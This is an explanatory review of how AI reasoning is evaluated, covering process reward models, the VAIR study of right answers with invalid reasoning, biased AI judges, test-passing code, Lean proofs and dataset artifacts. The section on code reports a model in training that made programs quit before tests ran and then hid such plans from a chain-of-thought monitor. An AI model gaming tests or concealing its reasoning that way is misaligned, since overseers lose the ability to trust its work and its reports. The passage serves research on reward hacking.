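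Human labels are expensive, so later developers often had a model produce them. The model continues a partial solution many times, and the label for the latest step is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The step labels therefore depend on the final answer, as an outcome reward does. If a step is wrong but the model corrects the error in seven continuations out of ten, the wrong step gets a score of 0.7. The labels therefore become less accurate as the model gets better at correcting errors.

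More recent methods try to make the judgement more careful. GenPRM, a process reward model from 2025, writes out a check of each paragraph before giving a verdict. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) combines process and outcome rewards, and includes a warning in its auditing prompt that reasoning can be flawed even if the answer is right. *Curing Miracle Steps* proposes rewards based on a grading rubric. All three methods need a judge that can spot a bad step in a solution with the right answer.

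### VAIR: right answers with invalid reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether models can do this. They altered sound solutions to school and competition problems, or the problems themselves, to make 1,001 cases with right answers and invalid reasoning. They call the collection VAIR, for Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning. Suppose a class has 24 students, half are reading, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. A sound solution finds 12 readers and 8 players, adds them to get 20, and subtracts 20 from 24 to get 4. VAIR's four kinds of flaw would change it as follows:

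- *Missing premises*: the question no longer gives the numbers, but the solution uses them anyway.
- *Shuffled reasoning*: the solution starts with 24 − 20 = 4 and only later works out where the 20 came from.
- *Missing reasoning*: the solution leaves out an essential step, such as adding 12 and 8.
- *Circular reasoning*: the solution declares that the answer must be 4 because only 4 completes the class.

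Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 for flawless work. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself. Each also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. The models were much worse at grading flawed solutions with right answers.

| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers marked down |
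|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| 195 people | 74.5% |

People solved 80.8% of the problems they tried, only about six points more than the share of these flawed solutions they caught. Sun and colleagues emphasise that this gap is much smaller than the models' gap. But people worked only on school problems, whereas the models also graded competition problems, which the models found harder. People also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. If sound and flawed solutions count equally, people score about 79%, GPT-5 at most 74% and Claude Fable 5 at least 87%. The best models are better graders than these people, though those models still miss about one flawed solution in six.

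Process reward models made similar mistakes, although they were trained specifically to judge steps. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. Of the VAIR solutions, it caught 91% of the circular ones and 49% of those with a missing step. Sun and colleagues suspect that labels based on outcomes are partly to blame. Another possible cause is that these models judge each step too much in isolation, so they may accept a correct calculation such as 24 − 20 = 4 even where it doesn't belong.

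The researchers also suspect that outcome rewards taught the reasoning models to look for the right answer instead of checking the argument. They didn't test this. A test would require comparing models that differ only in their training.

### Is a skipped step a flaw?

All nine models did poorly on solutions with missing reasoning, and people were close to chance. This may reflect disagreement about what a solution must show more than a failure to notice the gaps. In one VAIR problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution doesn't show the subtraction of 15 that gives 25 miles between the stops. DeepSeek R1 identified the omission, attributed it to mental arithmetic and gave full marks. Many teachers would do the same. The six worked examples given to the graders include a shuffled solution and one with missing premises,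 but none with a skipped step, so neither people nor models had much guidance on how to grade one.

Researchers disagree about whether skipped steps count as faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counts them as a fault, for example when a model answers a contest problem without showing any calculation. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an omitted proof as an error unless it leads to a false claim. This choice may partly explain why they found a lower rate of faulty solutions than other studies did.

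In a proof, a gap that the reader can't fill is a flaw, because it leaves the reader with no reason to believe the conclusion. But a skipped step is very little evidence of how a model reached its answer, and doesn't show that the model was right for the wrong reason, because the model may have done the step without writing it down.

The other kinds of flaw are less debatable, but not always clear. A grader should object when a solution uses numbers that aren't in the question. The shuffled solutions contain all the right calculations, and GPT-5.4 called the order of one "not ideal" but found no real logical flaw. That would be reasonable, except that under the instructions a shuffled solution earns only 1 point out of 3. Even the circular solutions can contain part of an argument. In one, the reason given for Jeff having 20 trucks is that 20 is the only number of trucks that, with twice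 as many cars, makes 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. The solution never does the sum, but checking that 20 + 40 = 60 is a good way to confirm the answer.

### Judges that are right for poor reasons

A stronger test of whether judges follow the argument keeps the solution the same and changes what the judge is told about the answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven models 82 physics solutions that had errors and wrong answers, and told them that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The judges flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had found the exact step where the solution first went wrong. When told that the wrong answer was correct, the judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases.

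When the researchers instead gave judges an error-free solution and a false "correct" answer, the judges flagged errors 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a correct step in the middle of the solution as wrong. Relying on a reliable answer key is sensible, but these judges reported nonexistent errors or missed real ones in the reasoning, in line with the key they were given.

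This also means that researchers can easily overestimate a judge. Eight judges given the true answers averaged 79.6% on a score that weights sound and faulty solutions equally. A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags every solution with a wrong answer would score 88.8%, even though it would miss every error behind a right answer. Having the true answer did not measurably help the judges find those errors. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, in 11 of 12 comparisons, giving four models the right answer made no significant difference to how well they spotted faulty steps.

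Judges can also reach the right verdict for a poor reason, which matters when their verdicts serve as rewards. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that compare two responses and explain which is better. In its example, someone feels terrible after freezing during a presentation, and one response is kind while the other is clinical. The reward model correctly prefers the kind response, but does so because that response has a bulleted list. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

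Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a judge in two ways. The first method rewarded it for reaching the right verdict, while the second rewarded it only if the verdict was right and its reason matched a reference. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences.

| Qwen3-14B as a judge | Right verdicts | Share of right verdicts with a poor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
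| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Outcome training slightly improved the verdicts but made the reasons worse. The reasons also got worse on the two other tests, though a smaller model showed little change. Wen and colleagues found an improvement in mathematics, and the number of possible answers may explain the difference. A judge choosing between two responses is right half the time by guessing, so β is at least 0.5, but a wrong argument rarely produces the right whole number in a contest problem.

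Poor reasons may also do practical harm. Lai and colleagues used two judges with almost equal accuracy to train the same model. The model kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge. With RRM-32B, which gave poor reasons for 59% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, the model's rewards kept rising while its performance on other tests collapsed. The two judges may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. The measure of poor reasons is also imperfect, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and judged the matches, and a response can be better for a reason that Gemini didn't mention.

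### Code that passes its tests

Rewarding a model for code that passes a set of tests has the same problem. Suppose a program should recognise leap years, and the tests check 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by four would pass, although it is wrong about 2100. A program that stores the three expected answers would also pass. Both would get the same outcome reward as a correct program.

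Rewarding only the final answer has worse consequences for code than for mathematics, where a right answer stays right however the model found it. People want code that works on inputs nobody has tested. Hidden tests with new inputs are a kind of shifted test. They help, but they catch only the mistakes that the test writers think of.

A model can also interfere with the tests. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), whose experiments Xu discusses, found that a model in training learned to make a program quit before the tests could run, which the system counted as success. When they also penalised chains of thought that revealed such plans, the model learned to keep cheating without writing the plans down, because the cheating itself was still rewarded.

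### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a *proof checker* such as Lean can verify every step of a proof. A person or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the assumptions or something already proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and give m + n as half their sum. Lean then checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). Automated tools can fill in routine steps, but the kernel checks those too.

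Lean would reject a proof with any of VAIR's flaws. A proof can't use a premise that isn't in the statement, refer to a result before proving it, or assume its own conclusion. If a step is missing and the tools can't supply it, Lean rejects the proof. A reward for an accepted proof is technically still an outcome reward, but the outcome depends on every step, so β, in Wen and colleagues' terms, is practically zero.

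If a model's proof passes Lean, mathematicians don't need to trust the model, or an AI judge, to know that the argument is valid. They still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Lean doesn't show how the model found the proof, but a complete proof is valid even if it began as a lucky guess.

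Most common-sense questions have no such checker. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that training with Lean requires problems that people can translate into its language and proofs that a program can check, which many domains lack. Someone could write "washing a car at a car wash requires the car to be there" as a formal premise, and Lean could derive that the owner should drive. But choosing that premise is the common-sense part of the problem, and Lean can't check whether it is true or whether the situation is an exception. Even the official answers can be doubtful. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might be waiting with a coffee for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the official answer is the train station. A version of the STaR model trained with hints explained that people wait for flights at airports and then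 answered "train station".

Trainers can still make guessing less rewarding by giving a model a reward only when it answers both a question and its twin correctly. A model that always says "drive" then gets no reward.

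## When an unintended rule is a wrong reason

Researchers can agree on how a model reached an answer but disagree about whether its method was a fault. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, and mathematicians could check the solution without knowing how the model had found it. A model that always recommends driving also gets the car wash question right, but it would fail the twin question about the gift card.

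### Does the reason matter?

Melanie Mitchell, whose group studied the grid puzzles, thinks it does. She told Quanta Magazine that people want "the right answer for the right reason, so you can trust these things", and not only in fields where they can verify the answers. The best argument for her view is that people will ask a model many questions beyond the few hundred or few thousand on a test. They can use its score to predict how well it will answer those questions only if the method behind the score also works on them.

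One of Mitchell's examples in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* is a set of letter puzzles, such as "If abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?" In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 beat people, or came close, on several tests of analogy that included such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then gave people and GPT models puzzles that used an alphabet with some letters reordered, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, so their original scores would have been a bad guide to how they handled new alphabets.

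Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that "it's more interesting and more productive to talk about what [the models] can do" than to explain their abilities away. A valid proof is still valid, and a working program still works, wherever it came from. Claims about how models work are also hard to establish and quickly go out of date. In 2025, for example, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck says those results are wrong and blames a training quirk that he says no longer affects models from GPT-5.5 onwards.

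But what a model can do includes how it would answer questions nobody has asked yet, and an ordinary test score may be weak evidence of that. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to run paired and shifted tests. Tal Linzen, one of the researchers behind HANS, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning. Both sides could probably accept that position.

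### Fair comparisons with people

Other researchers object to how people judge machines. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that performance can understate competence as well as overstate it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. To compare machines with people fairly, Firestone proposes giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

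In one notorious failure, image-recognition networks confidently labelled patterns of meaningless noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". People would not describe the patterns that way, but the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, which made the failure look less strange.

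A fair comparison can also confirm a difference between people and machines. Networks of this type did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned almost nothing from a million. Firestone found no unequal condition that could explain this gap and took it as a real lack of ability. The original experimenters blamed the networks' design, in which information never flows back to earlier layers. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that such visual reasoning might not require this feedback.

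*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the argument to language models and describes two mistakes. One, *auxiliary oversight*, is assuming that a model lacks an ability when it failed for an unrelated reason. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

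*Mechanistic chauvinism* means refusing to count a method as competent just because people use a different one. A model with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas a model that has memorised a giant table of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum outside the table. Levesque and colleagues accepted a similar argument of Turing's when they designed their schemas. In their summary of it, requiring a thinking machine to be biological, or to have a certain history, would be "arbitrary chauvinism".

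Millière and Rathkopf add that models can be "wrong for the wrong reasons". In one WinoGrande question, someone putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation as often as researchers choose, favoured the wrong answer, "jars", after a few repetitions and the correct one, "glow sticks", after more. Its training was the same both times, so missing knowledge alone can't explain the first answer. A shortcut can also interfere with a better rule. Small networks trained on a kind of addition sometimes learned a general method while memorised answers still interfered with it.

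The letter puzzles may be another case of auxiliary oversight. Webb and colleagues replied that the new alphabets require counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible and point out that people could look back at the alphabet. If this explanation is right, the models may have been able to make analogies, though they would still have been unreliable for solving those puzzles.

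Deciding which obstacles are unrelated to an ability takes judgement. Counting letters is hardly part of making an analogy. But noticing unstated requirements is a large part of common sense, so a reminder like Jo's follow-up question removes the main difficulty of the car wash question.

### Should a single word predict the answer?

Before looking for unintended rules, researchers have to decide which patterns in a dataset a model should not use. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict criterion. In a language-understanding task, they argue, no single word should give any information about the right answer. If there are k possible answers, then for every answer and every word,

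p(answer | word) = 1/k

The word "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful if the only goal is to sort reviews, but they object to relying on it if the goal is a machine that understands how language expresses opinions.

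Even in a fair dataset, some words will go with one answer slightly more often by luck. The researchers therefore use a standard statistical test. Let n be the number of times a word appears, p̂ the share of those cases with a particular answer, and p₀ the expected share, 1/k. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose a dataset asks whether the vehicle in a sentence is going fast or slowly, and each answer is right half the time. "Racecar" appears in 400 questions, and the answer is "fast" in 240 of them, or 60%. This gives

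z = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.25/400) = 0.1/0.025 = 4

A single word would be very unlikely to reach a z of 4 by luck. But SNLI contains 28,000 different words, so the researchers set a stricter threshold of about 5 for SNLI. By that standard, "racecar" would not count as an artifact. It would count if it appeared in 1,600 questions with the same share of 60%, because z would then be 8.

In SNLI, the test flagged many more words than earlier studies had, including common words such as "for" and "to", which were linked to the answer "neutral". To check whether a model had learned such links, the researchers gave ALBERT single words instead of full questions. For each answer, they compared the 50 words most strongly linked to it with the 50 least strongly linked. ALBERT gave the answer a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly linked words. The researchers acknowledge that one-word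 questions are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

Collecting more questions in the same way doesn't remove the bias. Suppose writers think of fast and slow racecars equally often but discard a share r of the slow ones because they seem odd. The share of fast racecars in the dataset will then be about 1/(2 − r). If writers discard a third of the slow ones, about 60% of the racecars will be fast, however many questions they write.

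In a large enough dataset, the test can detect biases that are too small to help a model much. For example, a word that appears with one of two answers 50.5% of the time has a z-score of 10 if it appears a million times, but a model would gain almost nothing by using it.

### Racecars are usually fast

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that removing every such cue may be impossible and would be undesirable. They imagine a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' criterion. A model can still memorise the pairs, and may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would require labelling "not good" positive half the time, which would leave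 the model nothing to learn.

Their other objection matters more for common sense, because many links between words and answers are knowledge about the world. People are usually happy to receive a gift, elephants are usually taller than zebras, and racecars are usually fast. All of these have exceptions, but speakers leave so much unsaid that listeners need default assumptions. Balancing the vehicle dataset would require as many slow racecars as fast ones. A model that learned about racecars only from the balanced dataset would have no reason to expect one to be fast.

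Levesque and colleagues removed the same association from a schema by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. This did no such damage because they were writing a test, so they removed a hint without changing what any program knew. A good test often has to remove or reverse an association that a model still has to learn somewhere. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data for testing and only "presumably" for training. The conflict between the needs of testing and training also matters less than it did in 2022, because researchers now mostly test models without fine-tuning them.

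The same association can be a cue in one question and the knowledge being tested in another. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) suggests distinguishing the two by asking whether changing a word would change the right answer. If many reviewers love pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict favourable reviews. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it unfavourable.

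In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", replacing the racecar with a delivery truck doesn't change which vehicle "it" refers to, so the link between racecars and speed is only a cue. But if the question is whether a racecar or a school bus has the higher top speed, replacing the racecar with a tractor changes the answer, so a model needs to know how fast racecars are.

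Eisenstein also shows that a fully balanced set of reviews would be unnatural, because half of the favourable ones would have to say something like "wasn't disappointing" and half of the unfavourable ones something like "wasn't great". Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly argues that, in language tasks, features that affect the answer are more common than purely accidental ones.

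Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that default assumptions can mislead. Many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, perhaps because a country's largest city is often its capital. They also don't want models to use stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, as defaults. And they want models to be able to indicate when they lack information. They gave RoBERTa a review whose writer said only that, "to my great surprise", the film was different from what they had expected. RoBERTa classified the review as positive with 99.99% confidence.

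### Three separate complaints

Someone who says that a model is right for the wrong reasons may mean any of the following:

- *The rule fails elsewhere.* The model gets the test questions right but would get similar questions wrong.
- *The rule is valid but not the human one.* The model's method keeps working, but people would do it differently.
- *The stated reason is not the operative one.* The model's explanation doesn't report what determined its answer.

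To show that an unintended rule fails elsewhere, researchers need questions on which it and the intended rule give different answers. In "The school bus zoomed by the racecar because it was going so fast", "it" is the bus, but a model that relies only on the association between racecars and speed will choose the racecar. A model that has learned the association but also uses the words "zoomed by" will choose correctly. A high score on a partial-input test is not enough to establish such a failure, as Srikanth and Rudinger showed by rewriting premises. Almost any rule of thumb fails somewhere, so it also matters how likely the failures are in practice.

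Finding out which feature of a situation drives a choice can take many years. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. They nearly always reached for the helper, apparently because they preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both, babies chose each puppet equally often. The original study's first author then challenged the new scenes, and in 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet.

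To call a rule valid but not human, researchers need evidence of how the model reached its answers and evidence that the rule keeps working. The model's stated rule, as in the grid puzzles, can provide some evidence of the method, and so can an examination of its internal calculations. Checking that the rule keeps working requires new questions, and about half of the models' unintended grid rules failed on the next grid. If a rule passes, whether its strangeness matters depends on the purpose. It matters to a psychologist who uses a network as a model of the human mind and needs it to work as people do, but not to someone who only wants correct sums. An unfamiliar method can also make mistakes harder to anticipate.

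Researchers can learn almost nothing from a model's accuracy about whether it used the reason it gives, so they need experiments like those with planted hints. A model could use a sound method but describe a different one. Its answers would then be reliable, but its explanations would mislead anyone checking them. If a model admitted to picking the longest option, its explanation would be faithful, but its rule would still be bad.

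### Human shortcuts and unhuman methods

People use shortcuts too. A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may pick the longest option, and a teacher would not count that as knowledge just because a person did it.

Associations also mislead people when they read. In *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas*, Davis describes someone who puts a chair in a doorway to keep the dogs out of the kitchen, "but it was too narrow". "It" must be the chair, since a narrow chair would let the dogs past, but readers may struggle to see this because they associate "narrow" more with doorways. Davis also misread an article about a novelist, Jim Powell, who had found letters from the writer George Meredith "to his great-great-grandmother". Davis first thought she was Meredith's, because people write to their relatives, but she was Powell's. Meredith was unlikely to have had a living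 great-great-grandmother, since few people do.

It would therefore be unfair to machines to assume that people always follow the intended rule. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term *anthropofabulation* for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. In the car wash survey, more than a quarter of people chose to walk. But Davis corrected the mistake about the letters on a later reading. Rules of thumb do much less harm when their users can notice that the details of a case make them inapplicable.

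Some methods are welcome even though no person could use them. In the 1990s, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using brute-force search, working through enormous numbers of possible moves. This is very different from how people play, but it works in positions that are new to the program. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is harder to understand. Mitchell says it relies on complex statistical associations that nobody has identified but that seem to work. Asked whether it matters if researchers understand such a process, she said it depends.

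Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and biologists can compare AlphaFold's predictions with structures measured in a laboratory. But common sense covers an unlimited range of situations, including ones that no test writer has thought of. A single answer is often easy to check, as with the car wash question, but people give their errands to an AI system partly to avoid thinking about such details.
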